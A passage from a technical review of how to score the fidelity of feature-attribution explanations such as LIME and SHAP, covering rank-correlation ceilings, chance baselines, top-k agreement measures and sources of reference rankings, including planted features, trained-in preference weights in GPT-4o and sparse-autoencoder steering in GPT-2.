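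Finally, the equation in the paper has an extra factor of $1/F$ in front of the sum. A correlation is at most 1, so this factor would cap the score at $1/F$. German Credit, one of the paper's three datasets, has 20 features, so its cap would be 0.05. The paper reports fidelity scores as high as 0.27 on that dataset, so the factor is presumably a misprint. Schwarzschild and colleagues also misprint a formula. They write Spearman's correlation without subtracting the averages in the denominator, which would give two identical rankings of ten features a correlation of 0.21 instead of 1.

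### The highest possible score

The 0.52 for a perfect explanation comes from comparing a list that has two values with a ranking that has ten. A straight line can't fit the two exactly. In general, let the classifier use $m$ of the $F$ features, and let the explanation contain no ties. Give the top-ranked feature $F$ points, the next one $F-1$, and so on down to 1. The points have mean $(F+1)/2$ and variance $(F^2-1)/12$, and the used/unused indicator has variance $m(F-m)/F^2$. If $\bar p$ is the average number of points of the used features, Pearson's formula simplifies to

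$$\rho = \left(\bar p - \frac{F+1}{2}\right)\sqrt{\frac{12\,m}{(F-m)(F^2-1)}}.$$

The best explanation puts the $m$ used features in the top $m$ places. Then $\bar p$ exceeds the mean by $(F-m)/2$, and the score reaches its ceiling:

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{3m(F-m)}{F^2-1}}.$$

| Features in total | 1 used | 2 used | 5 used | Half used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
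| 20 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.87 |

Raw scores are therefore not comparable between classifiers. A score of 0.38 is the maximum possible when the classifier uses one of 20 features, but less than half the maximum when it uses ten. Averaging over datasets with different numbers of features mixes scales. Adding irrelevant columns to a dataset also lowers the maximum, even if the explainer still ranks every used feature first.

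Dividing by the ceiling solves this, and the result has a simple interpretation. Let AUC be the probability that a randomly chosen used feature ranks above a randomly chosen unused one. (The name stands for "area under the curve", from a graph used to evaluate classifiers.) A feature's points equal one plus the number of features it outranks. Summed over the used features, this comes to $m(F-m)\,\text{AUC}$ for the unused features they outrank, $m(m-1)/2$ for each other, and $m$ for the ones. So $\bar p$ exceeds the mean by $(F-m)(\text{AUC} - \tfrac12)$, and

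$$\rho = \rho_{\max}\,(2\,\text{AUC} - 1).$$

The rescaled score $2\,\text{AUC}-1$ is 1 when every used feature outranks every unused one, 0 when the two groups are evenly mixed, and -1 when the order is completely wrong. For the lender's classifier:

| Position of gender | Raw score | Score divided by ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| 3rd | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 5th | 0.06 | 0.11 |
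| 10th | -0.52 | -1.00 |

A score well below 1 can still mean that the used feature ranked fairly high. LIME scored 0.23 in Carmichael and Scheirer's COMPAS experiment. If there had been ten features, as in the lender's example, that score would mean that LIME ranked race between third and fourth on average.

The rescaled score also handles ties in the explanation better. In the lender's example, the exact SHAP values are zero for every feature except gender. If the software gives the nine zeros their average rank, rho is 1. If it breaks the ties by column order, or if rounding errors separate the zeros, rho is 0.52, although the explanation is the same for an auditor's purposes. AUC normally counts a tie between a used and an unused feature as half a success, so $2\,\text{AUC}-1$ equals 1 in either case. LIME also produces ties, because a cap on the number of features in its formula leaves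 the others at zero. When an explainer gives every feature the same attribution, $2\,\text{AUC}-1$ equals 0, while rho is undefined because the ranks don't vary. Neither score is meaningful if the classifier uses all of the features or none.

Rescaled scores still aren't fully comparable, because the score for a given position depends on the number of features. If a classifier uses only gender and the explanation ranks it fifth among 100 features, the rescaled score is 0.92, since gender outranks 95 of the 99 others. An auditor who reads only the top three features would still miss it. With ten features, the same position scores 0.11. When the classifier uses a single feature, all of these scores depend only on that feature's position for a given number of features, so reporting how often it came first, second, third and so on is clearer.

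### Chance

An explainer that orders the features completely at random has an expected score of 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{F-1}$. For ten features this is 0.33, and for 100 it is 0.10. The formula holds for any reference, with or without ties.

A perfect explanation of the lender's classifier thus scores only 1.6 standard deviations above chance. When a classifier uses only one feature, no single explanation can score more than $\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.7) standard deviations above chance, however many features there are. Counting directly leads to the same conclusion, because a random order of ten features puts gender first one time in ten.

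Averaging over many applicants reduces random variation less when their scores are correlated. If the explainer drew a new random order for each of 100 applicants, the standard deviation of the average would fall to 0.033. If it drew one random order and used it for everybody, all 100 scores would be identical, and their average would vary as much as a single score. Real explainers presumably fall between these extremes, since they are likely to make similar mistakes on similar applicants. Treating every applicant as independent evidence therefore exaggerates how certain the average is.

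A better precaution is to vary the classifier. With ten classifiers that each base their decisions on a different one of the ten features, an explainer that always gives the same order will do well on some and badly on others, and its average score will be exactly zero.

An average correlation can also hide differences between applicants. If gender ranks first for half of the applicants and last for the other half, the average is zero, as it would be for a random explainer, even though half of the explanations would reveal that the lender uses gender.

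### When the reference ranks every feature

Some classifiers, such as linear ones, allow a finer comparison because sorting the features by the size of their coefficients gives a full reference ranking. If neither ranking has ties, the maximum correlation is 1 and the shortcut formula works. However, both rho and tau still give the bottom of the ranking as much weight as the top.

Suppose a full reference ranks ten features and the first one largely determines the decisions. Explanation A ranks this feature fifth, so the next four each move up by one. The squared rank differences sum to 16 + 4 = 20, so rho is $1 - 120/990$, or 0.88. Only four of the 45 pairs are discordant, so tau is 0.82. Both scores look good even though the explanation ranks the most important feature fifth. With a used/unused reference that lists only this feature as used, rho would be 0.06 for the same explanation.

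Now suppose that only the first two features matter and the other eight have negligible effects. Explanation B ranks the first two correctly and reverses the order of the other eight. The squared differences add up to 168, so rho is -0.02 and tau is -0.24, which is no better than a random explanation would score, even though B ranks both important features correctly.

The second problem is probably common. Many classifiers rely mainly on a few features and have a long tail of small coefficients, whose order may change if someone retrains the classifier on slightly different data.

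### Six measures of agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists when they would say that two explanations of the same prediction disagree. Twenty-one mentioned different top features, typically looking at the top five to ten. Eighteen counted a different order among the top features as disagreement, and 19 counted a different sign. One gave the example of a past bankruptcy that counts towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Sixteen also compared particular pairs of features, such as salary and credit score.

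Krishna and colleagues defined six measures based on these answers. Let $T_a$ and $T_b$ be the sets of the $k$ features with the largest absolute attributions in explanations $a$ and $b$.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement (top-k overlap) | $\lvert T_a \cap T_b \rvert / k$ |
| Rank agreement | $\lvert \{s \in T_a \cap T_b : \text{rank}_a(s) = \text{rank}_b(s)\} \rvert / k$ |
| Sign agreement | $\lvert \{s \in T_a \cap T_b : \text{sign}_a(s) = \text{sign}_b(s)\} \rvert / k$ |
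| Signed rank agreement | as above, requiring both the same rank and the same sign |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's rho over a chosen set of features |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs, within a chosen set, that both explanations put in the same order |

They designed the measures to compare two explainers. Replacing one of the explanations with a reference turns each measure into a fidelity score, and Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, do this with the coefficients of logistic regression models. Applied to explanations A and B, the measures that ignore signs give:

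| Measure | A: decisive feature falls to fifth | B: eight negligible features reversed | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.88 | -0.02 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.82 | -0.24 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| Feature agreement, k = 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Feature agreement, k = 5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement, k = 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Rank agreement, k = 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

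Pairwise rank agreement doesn't solve the problem, because without ties it equals $(1+\tau)/2$, which is Kendall's tau rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With ties, the formula that Krishna and colleagues give also depends on the order of the columns. For each pair of features with $i$ before $j$ in the table, it records only whether $i$ outranks $j$, so a tie counts the same as $j$ outranking $i$. If the reference is a used/unused list for the lender's classifier and gender is the first column, a perfect explanation can score anywhere from 0.2 to 1, depending on how it orders the nine irrelevant features.

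Feature agreement orders A and B correctly at $k=2$ but reverses them at $k=5$, where A gets a full score because the decisive feature is still in the top five. The choice of $k$ therefore needs a justification, such as the number of used features or the number of reasons a lender will give an applicant. If the reference only labels features as used or unused, setting $k$ to the number of used features makes feature agreement the share of used features that appear in the top $k$ places.

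A random ordering of $F$ features has an expected feature agreement of $k/F$, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance when $k$ is half of $F$. Agarwal and colleagues avoid choosing a single $k$ by averaging over what they describe as all possible values. A random explainer should then score a little over 0.5, but the reported figure for random attributions, on credit data with 23 features, is 0.149. This fits an average over values of $k$ up to roughly a quarter of the number of features, so the range of $k$ is worth checking before comparing new results with these.

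Rank agreement gives credit only for features in the correct position. In A, the top five contain the right features, but each is in the wrong place, so the score is zero. One misplaced feature at the top is enough to shift everything below it. Rank correlation and rank agreement can also give opposite results about which dataset an explainer does better on. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests on logistic regression, LIME had a higher rank correlation on the credit data than on census income data (0.946 against 0.876), but a lower rank agreement (0.682 against 0.875).

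The sign measures require signed reference values, which a list of used and unused features doesn't provide. The sign must also have the same meaning in the reference and the explanation. For example, in a linear model of the risk of refusal, income has a negative coefficient because more income lowers the risk. The sign of income's interventional SHAP value also depends on whether the applicant's income is above or below average, so it is positive for an applicant with a below-average income. Both signs are correct, but sign agreement counts them as a mismatch.

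### More weight at the top

A score can give lower places gradually less weight instead of ignoring everything below place $k$. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) replaces each feature's rank with its inverse, so that first place counts 1, second ½ and tenth 0.1. It then correlates these numbers with how much the prediction changes when each feature is set to a baseline value. To use the same weights with a reference ranking, one can take Pearson's correlation between its inverse ranks and the explanation's. Explanation A then scores 0.33 and B scores 0.88, and B should score higher, as one would want.

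On the lender's used/unused list, an explanation scores 0.90 with inverse ranks if it places gender first, 0.26 if second and 0.05 if third. With plain ranks, the scores are 0.52, 0.41 and 0.29. The steeper scale suits an auditor who will look at only one or two features, but it may penalize an explanation too heavily for placing gender a close second.

This steepness is a problem when two features matter almost equally. Swapping the first two of ten features reduces rho only to 0.99, but reduces the inverse-rank correlation to 0.64. Such a large penalty is unjustified if the classifier's coefficients for those features are 0.50 and 0.49. On three credit datasets, Chatterjee and colleagues found Spearman correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 between their faithfulness score and the usual version, which uses the attributions themselves rather than inverse ranks. The two scores therefore measure something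 similar, but this does not show that inverse ranks are the right weights.

Other measures also give more weight to the top of the ranking. Weighted versions of Kendall's tau give more weight to discordant pairs that involve high-ranked features. Rank-biased overlap averages the top-k overlap over all values of $k$, with weights that shrink by a constant factor as $k$ grows. Both require choosing how quickly the weights decrease, just as top-k overlap requires choosing $k$.

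### Correlating the attributions themselves

The main argument against using ranks at all is that near-ties can distort the correlation. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, give the example of a classifier that judges whether the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great" is positive. One explainer gives the first six words scores rising from 0.01 to 0.06 in steps of 0.01, and gives "great" 1.00. Another gives the first six words the same scores in reverse order and gives "great" 0.80. Both score "great" far above the other words, but Kendall's tau is -0.43 because 15 of the 21 word pairs are discordant. Pearson's correlation on the raw attributions is 0.99, so Jukić and colleagues recommend it for comparing explainers.

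Pearson's correlation can also give sensible scores for the two errors for which rho is misleading. Suppose the reference for explanation A gives the decisive feature an attribution of 1 and the other nine features 0.09 down to 0.01. If A assigns the same ten numbers in its own order, Pearson's correlation is -0.05. For explanation B, suppose the reference gives the two important features 1 and 0.8 and the other eight 0.08 down to 0.01. If B reverses the order of those eight, the correlation is still 0.99.

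The experiments of Jukić and colleagues support their recommendation less well than the example does. They compared four explainers on two text classifiers and four datasets. Pearson's correlation was consistently higher than tau, except where two explainers agreed perfectly, and they concluded that tau was too sensitive to trivial differences. But tau tends to be lower even without near-ties. For two variables with a joint normal distribution, $\tau = \tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$, where $r$ is Pearson's correlation. In one comparison of explainers, $r$ was 0.45 and tau was 0.31, close to the 0.30 that the formula predicts. In another, on film reviews, $r$ was 0.60 and tau was 0.28 instead of the predicted 0.41, so near-ties may explain part of that gap. The formula is only a rough guide, because attributions need not follow a normal distribution, but the higher values of Pearson's correlation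 are not in themselves evidence that it is the better measure.

One large attribution can also dominate Pearson's correlation, which matters in an audit. Suppose a lender's classifier relies mostly on income and less on gender, with reference attributions of 1 for income, 0.2 for gender and 0 for eight other features, including savings. An explanation assigns 1 to income, 0.2 to savings and 0 to everything else. Pearson's correlation is 0.96, even though the explanation hides the classifier's unlawful use of gender. Spearman's rho, with average ranks for ties, is 0.50, as is feature agreement at $k=2$.

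Raw values are also hard to compare across explainers, because LIME returns coefficients and SHAP divides up a prediction. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 considered the attributions of different explainers not directly comparable for this reason. A difference in overall scale is harmless, since multiplying all of an explainer's attributions by the same positive number leaves Pearson's correlation unchanged. But SHAP's attributions also depend on the applicant's distance from the average, which varies by feature. This can change the order of the features as well as the sizes of their attributions, so switching to ranks doesn't remove the difference.

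Schwarzschild and colleagues, who train classifiers on which different explainers agree more often, use both Pearson and Spearman correlation. They show why both are needed with two pairs of explanations. In one pair, the attributions have a Pearson correlation of 1, but the rankings differ a lot. In the other, the absolute attributions are identical, so Spearman's rho is 1, but Pearson's correlation is -0.83 because it takes the signs into account. For a fidelity score, reporting the two numbers separately is safer than blending them, since a blend of 1 and -0.83 would look like weak agreement without showing that the explanations differ only in sign.

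### Magnitudes

Rawal and colleagues object to the six measures more generally. They consider two linear models that make similar predictions from two features. One has coefficients 0.7 and 0.3, and the other has 0.5 and 0.3. Any explanation that gives both features positive attributions, with a larger one for the first, gets the same score for both models on all six measures, even though the relative importance of the features differs between the models. They conclude that such measures reward the same explanation for different models, when a good evaluation should reveal the differences.

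The example is correct, but the conclusion is too broad, because scores based on order do depend on the model. Evaluators can build a new reference for each model, as Agarwal and colleagues do by using each logistic regression's own coefficients. If the second model had coefficients 0.3 and 0.5, its reference ranking would be reversed, and the explanation that scored 1 on rank correlation for the first model would score -1 for the second. (With two features, rank correlation is 1 or -1 unless there is a tie, although Rawal and colleagues call it undefined.) Scores based on order miss only differences between models that leave the order and the signs unchanged.

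Those differences can still matter. Two classifiers can both rank income above gender even if one gives gender a hundredth of income's weight and the other gives it nine tenths. A used/unused list loses even more information, because it treats a feature with a coefficient of 0.001 like one with a coefficient of 1. The metric then heavily penalizes an explanation that ranks the nearly irrelevant feature last, even though the omission is small. Counting a feature as used only if its effect exceeds a threshold would reduce this problem, but the threshold would also need to be justified.

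Pearson's correlation also can't distinguish 0.7 and 0.3 from 0.5 and 0.3 in Rawal and colleagues' example, because with only two features it is always 1 or -1 as long as the two values differ. Comparing shares would distinguish them, since the first feature has 70% of the total weight in one model and 62.5% in the other, but this requires attributions that are meant to be read as shares of the same quantity as the coefficients. Rawal and colleagues' own score, AXE, uses an explanation only to select its top few features, so it also ignores the sizes of their attributions.

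They also object that if one fixed list of coefficients serves as the reference for every applicant, an explainer scores best by giving everyone the same explanation. This is appropriate for the lender's classifier, which decides every case by gender. But a single list would penalise correct explanations of the classifier that switches from savings to late payments at age 25. For that classifier, the reference has to change with the applicant as well as with the model, so the evaluators need to know which part of the rule applies to each applicant.

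## Where the reference ranking comes from

Scoring an explanation by rank correlation assumes that the reference ranking is correct. This assumption is safe for the lender's classifier, because whoever wrote the rule knows that only gender matters. To get a reference for other explanations, evaluators build a classifier with known workings, train known preferences into a model, intervene on a model and measure the effect, or borrow a ranking from another explainer or from people. If the reference is wrong or answers a different question from the explanation, even a correct explanation gets a low score.

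### Classifiers with a known formula

Written rules give the simplest reference. If the classifier is a rule list or a decision tree, evaluators can treat the features in the rule that fired, or on the case's path through the tree, as the ones it used. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, distinguish such checks from those in which evaluators design only the data and hope that the model learns the intended features. If an explainer ranks gender last for the lender's classifier, the reason can't be that the model learned something unexpected. However, a perfect score shows only that the explainer works on that classifier.

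Linear models supply a full ranking through their coefficients. Agarwal and colleagues used the coefficients of logistic regressions in this way and explained up to 1,000 test cases per dataset. Their average rank correlations on two of the datasets were:

| Explainer | Home-equity credit | Census income |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the output | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.876 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.319 |
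| Slope times feature value | 0.291 | 0.215 |
| Random attributions | 0.002 | 0.003 |

Most of this table follows from algebra, so SHAP's low score doesn't show that it is a poor explainer. If a logistic regression with coefficients $\beta_i$ outputs the probability $p$, the slope for feature $i$ is $p(1-p)\beta_i$. Since $p(1-p)$ is the same for every feature, sorting features by slope reproduces the order of the coefficients. The SHAP value, $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ for a linear score, also depends on how far the applicant is from the average. Suppose debts have a coefficient of 0.5 and late payments 0.3, both measured in standard deviations from the mean. An applicant with average debts, and late payments two standard deviations above average, gets a SHAP value of 0 for debts and 0.6 for late payments. These values are correct, but they rank the two features in the opposite order from the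 coefficients. Multiplying the slope by the feature's value scores about as badly as SHAP, presumably for the same reason.

Carmichael and Scheirer make this objection to two earlier studies that used raw coefficients to judge LIME and SHAP. They point out that LIME's coefficients also need converting, because LIME rescales the data before fitting its formula. Coefficients are a sensible reference for a developer who wants to know which feature the model is most sensitive to, but a refused applicant who asks what counted against her needs the contributions.

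Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, built their reference from contributions. Their models are sums of terms,

$$F(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_{D_j}),$$

where $D_j$ is the set of features in term $j$. Each $f_j$ can be as complicated as one likes, even a neural network, and its value is the true contribution of that term. When a term combines several features, the formula doesn't say how to divide its value among them. The benchmark then adds up the explainer's attributions for all the features that the term links together, and compares the total with the term's value. If a risk score is $f_1(\text{gender}, \text{income}) + f_2(\text{savings})$, the attributions of gender and income together should equal $f_1$.

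The error is the cosine distance between the true and the explained contributions. It is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. On models trained on real data, the average errors were:

| Data | Type of additive model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | fitted curves | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| | neural networks | 0.182 | 0.001 |
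| Reoffending (COMPAS) | fitted curves | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| | neural networks | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| Home-equity credit | fitted curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| | neural networks | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits | neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

SHAP now wins everywhere, including on the home-equity data, where LIME had beaten it by 0.946 to 0.291. The two benchmarks differ in their models and measures as well as their reference. But SHAP's near-perfect results are also close to guaranteed. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values of its parts, and the values for one part add up to its output minus its average output. For each linked group of features, exact interventional SHAP values therefore add up to the group's true contribution minus its average. The benchmark adds that average back before comparing, so exact SHAP would have zero error on every model in it. The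 small errors that remain measure how well the software approximates SHAP's own target, not whether that target is the right one.

The same reasoning explains a result that Carmichael and Scheirer found surprising. A version of SHAP that estimates conditional values did worse than ordinary SHAP, with errors of 0.111 and 0.209 on the house-price models. Conditional values give correlated features some of each other's credit, which is scored as an error when the reference is made of the formula's own terms.

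Adding up attributions within a group can also hide errors from an auditor. If the model's first term is $f_1(\text{gender}, \text{income})$, an explanation can give all of the term's value to income and none to gender without lowering its score. If one term contains every feature, any explanation whose attributions add up to the output gets a perfect score. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore report a second number for how closely the terms and the attributions match. It averages, over linked pairs, the number of shared features divided by the number of features in either. Separate attributions for gender and income score ½ against a term that contains both. For LIME and SHAP, the number was 0.979 on house prices but 0.659 on the credit data, so the near-zero errors on the credit data are weaker evidence about individual features.

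The benchmark can expose serious failures when a model does isolate a sensitive feature. The house-price data include a variable computed from the share of Black residents in each town. One neural network used this variable, and SHAP recovered its effect with an error of 0.129 times the effect's interquartile range. LIME's error was 3.04 times that range because it found only the average size of the effect. MAPLE, which fits local linear models using decision trees, missed the effect entirely.

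Carmichael and Scheirer also generated 2,000 random formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features, some of them unused. All five explainers they tested became less accurate as the number of features, interactions and features per interaction grew. SHAP explained 91% of the formulas, but LIME explained only 39%. The large formulas that LIME could explain were the simpler ones, so it appeared to improve with more features. Comparisons between explainers should use the cases that all of them could handle, or count the failures.

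Typical neural networks contain more interactions than these formulas. Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that an explainer that fails on additive models should not be expected to do well on a black box, and that one that passes may still fail elsewhere. The second conclusion is sound, but the first assumes that black boxes are harder in every respect, which their own results give some reason to doubt. LIME's error on the COMPAS data was 0.781 for the fitted curves and 0.062 for the neural networks.

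### Planted features

Evaluators can test explainers on models without a readable formula by training the models to depend on features the evaluators choose. Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) did this in *Data Staining* with classifiers that labelled film, phone and book reviews as positive or negative. They picked two words at random, found the training reviews that contained both, and gave all of those reviews whichever label was rarer among them. For example, if most reviews containing both "cotton" and "candy" were negative, they labelled them all positive. A classifier trained on the altered data should learn that the two words together mean a positive review.

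Before testing any explainer, Sippy and colleagues checked that the classifier's predictions matched the planted rule on unseen reviews containing both words. They required 90% agreement and got 95% on average. They then ran the explainers on reviews whose label the rule had reversed, because the planted words are the most likely cause of those predictions. Each explanation's score was the share of the two planted words that appeared among its top one to five words. They compared LIME, SHAP and a greedy explainer, which ranks words by how much removing them changes the output.

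The greedy explainer was best or among the best on most of the black-box models (random forests, boosted trees and neural networks). On decision trees it consistently trailed LIME and SHAP, and on logistic regression the three did about equally well. A test on decision trees alone would have ranked the explainers wrongly for most of the black boxes, which is direct evidence against assuming that results on simple models carry over to black boxes.

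Sippy and colleagues were surprised that the greedy explainer succeeded, because it ignores interactions and the planted rule is an interaction. But this rule needs both words, so removing either one stops it from applying, and an explainer that removes each word separately will detect both. If either word had been enough, removing only one would have changed nothing, as with the applicant who has both late payments and large debts. The greedy explainer may therefore have done better than it would with another planted rule, and Sippy and colleagues warn that their rules may suit it.

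Agreement on predictions also doesn't prove that the model uses the planted words. Agarwal and colleagues give an example with four features, A to D. The labels depend only on A and B, but C is closely correlated with A, and D with B. A model can then be very accurate using only C and D, and an explanation that correctly names C and D scores zero.

Sippy and colleagues answer that correlated words penalise all explainers equally on average, so repeating the experiment with new words makes comparisons fair. They imagine two equally good explainers and a planted word with an exact duplicate, where each explainer names either word with probability ½. In one run, the first explainer loses to the second with probability ¼, and it loses all of $n$ runs with probability $1/4^n$. That is correct, but an explainer doesn't need to lose every run to end up behind. After five runs, the number they used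 for each pair of dataset and model, the probability that the two are level is only

$$\binom{10}{5}\Big/2^{10} \approx 0.25,$$

so one of two equally good explainers would lead three times out of four. Their data were less extreme, with correlations between words of at most 0.62, and the greedy explainer's lead recurred across several models and datasets.

More runs cannot remove a bias, however. Suppose one explainer always names the word the model uses, while another spreads credit over every word that predicts the output. Whenever the model has learned the duplicate instead of the planted word, the faithful explainer misses the planted word and the other may find it, which gives the less faithful explainer an unfair advantage.

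Sippy and colleagues could check directly whether simple models had learned the planted words. Those words always ranked at the top of the feature importances of the logistic regressions and decision trees. This makes it more plausible that the black boxes learned them too, but there is no such check for a black box.

Agarwal and colleagues tried to solve the problem by making the features independent. Their generator produces well-separated clusters of cases, chooses at random which features determine the label in each cluster (one in four on average), and gives those features random weights between −1 and 1. Without correlations, no other feature can stand in for a relevant one. They state a theorem that the most accurate model trained on such data follows the planted explanation. But a trained model is rarely the most accurate one possible, and it can ignore a feature with a weight of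 0.01 and lose almost no accuracy. Making the features independent also removes the correlations that cause many disagreements between explainers, so success on such data is weak evidence that an explainer will work for applicants whose income, savings and job tenure are correlated.

### Trained-in weights

Researchers can also train a known quantity into a model and then measure how much of it the model learned. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability* with two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, most with names from fiction or myth, who each faced one type of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute got a random weight $\omega_i$ between −100 and 100, and the decision-maker always chose the option with the larger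 weighted sum $\sum_i \omega_i o_i$, where $o_i$ is the option's normalised value on attribute $i$. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights.

They then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and estimated the learned weights from these choices by logistic regression. Separately, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The explanation being scored here is the model's own report, so no explainer is involved. A second round of fine-tuning gave the models examples of correct reports for half of the characters, and the researchers tested them on the other half. The correlations (Pearson's) were:

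| Weights compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended and learned | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Learned, and reported by a model without the training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Learned and reported, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned and reported, after training on reports as well | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows why the measuring step matters. Even if GPT-4o had described its learned weights perfectly, its report would have correlated only 0.84 with the intended weights. Scoring reports against the intended weights would have counted shortcomings in the training as errors in the report. The second row rules out common sense as the source of the accurate reports, since a model that hadn't seen the choices could not guess the weights.

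The regression can estimate five weights only roughly from fifty choices, and this error lowers the correlation even for a perfect report. The regression also assumes that the model adds up weighted attributes, which Plunkett and colleagues had trained it to do. The high correlations in the first row suggest that it largely did.

In a further experiment they asked the models to choose for 100 new characters whom the training had not covered. Training on reports raised the correlation between used and reported weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging evidence that the improvement is not limited to planted preferences, but nobody designed the rule behind these choices, so the reference came only from the regression. The regression would produce five weights even for a model that refused every flat below a certain size.

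Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect to answer or whether fine-tuning on choices also taught them, as a side effect, to give matching descriptions. This doesn't affect a fidelity score, which measures only whether the report matches the choices, but it matters to anyone who wants to trust reports about other kinds of decisions, which the experiments did not cover.

### Steering internal features

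When the rule is unknown and nobody planted it, evaluators can change a feature and record what happens. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Their features were 32,768 internal quantities of the model rather than words in its input. They came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many components, most of which are zero.

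Xie and Al-Moubayed trained small classifiers, known as probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. One probe was linear and the other was a neural network. They then used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output. To get the reference ranking, they steered the language model by increasing one feature at a time and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They did this for the 116 features that had a non-zero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of sentences.

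The importance correlation compares the sizes of the scores with the sizes of the effects, and the directional correlation takes the signs into account:

| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |

With 116 features, the correlation for a random ranking has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{115}$, or 0.09, so SHAP's importance correlations are weak but probably real. Its directional correlations are indistinguishable from zero. Xie and Al-Moubayed also repeated the test on ten random draws of 20 features, and none of the 150 results remained significant after correction for the number of tests. This adds little evidence, because with 20 features the standard deviation is 0.23 and the test would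 usually miss a true correlation of 0.26. For the linear probe, the importance correlation again averaged 0.26 over the ten draws.

SHAP explained the probe, while the effects came from the language model, so a low correlation doesn't show that SHAP misdescribes the probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this setup deliberately, to test whether a feature matters to the language model itself. For the linear probe, SHAP's values are exact, so a low correlation there can't come from an error about the probe. The probe may rely on different features from the ones that move the language model towards "wonderful".

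The near-zero directional result for the linear probe has a further cause. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's SHAP value over 2,000 sentences, which for a linear probe with weights $w_j$ gives

$$\Phi_j = w_j(\bar x_j - \mu_j),$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the feature's mean over those sentences and $\mu_j$ its mean over 100 background sentences. Both samples come at random from the same collection, so the difference between the means is chance, and its sign is as good as a coin flip. Multiplying the weights by random signs destroys the information about direction that they contain, and the weights by themselves did reach 0.41. The researchers also compared each sentence's own SHAP values with the effects of switching features off in that sentence. When they kept only the features that were active in the sentence, the directional correlations were small but positive, at 0.14 for the linear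 probe and 0.09 for the neural network.

The effects also depend on how one intervenes. The main results come from steering only at the last word of each sentence, where the probe reads the features. Steering at every word lowered SHAP's importance correlation for the neural network from 0.28 to 0.21, which was no longer significant. An intervention directly measures what a model depends on, but only for the size, place and output that the experimenter chose. It can test an explanation only if it acts on the same model and measures the same output that the explanation describes.

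### Agreement with other explainers

The easiest reference to get is another explainer's ranking. Using one became prominent through a dispute over attention, the mechanism by which many language models give some words more weight than others when they combine information from a text. Attention weights seem to rank the words already. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace compared them with two simple attribution methods, one based on gradients and one that leaves out a word at a time. The models were BiLSTMs, networks that read a text word by word in both directions. Kendall's tau between the rankings was low, and Jain and Wallace concluded that attention is not explanation. Others then presented higher agreement with such methods as evidence that their own versions of attention were more faithful.

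Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) tested the practice in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*. They trained a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a small version of the language model BERT, on five datasets. In two, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In the other three, it was to decide whether one sentence follows from another or whether two questions are duplicates. For 500 test texts per dataset and model, they compared attention with LIME, Integrated Gradients, a related method called DeepLIFT, and two approximations of SHAP built on the last two.

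Attention agreed poorly with everything, with average taus between 0.01 and 0.32 on the BiLSTM and between 0.05 and 0.27 on DistilBERT. But on DistilBERT the established explainers agreed with each other no better. LIME and DeepLIFT had a tau of 0.003 on the question pairs, and the two approximations of SHAP, which aim at the same quantity, had 0.04 on one set of film reviews. An earlier version of the work, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), *Order in the Court*, gives overall averages, which leave out the comparisons between each SHAP approximation and the method it is built on:

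| Average Kendall's tau | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Between the other explainers | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Between attention and the other explainers | 0.18 | 0.17 |

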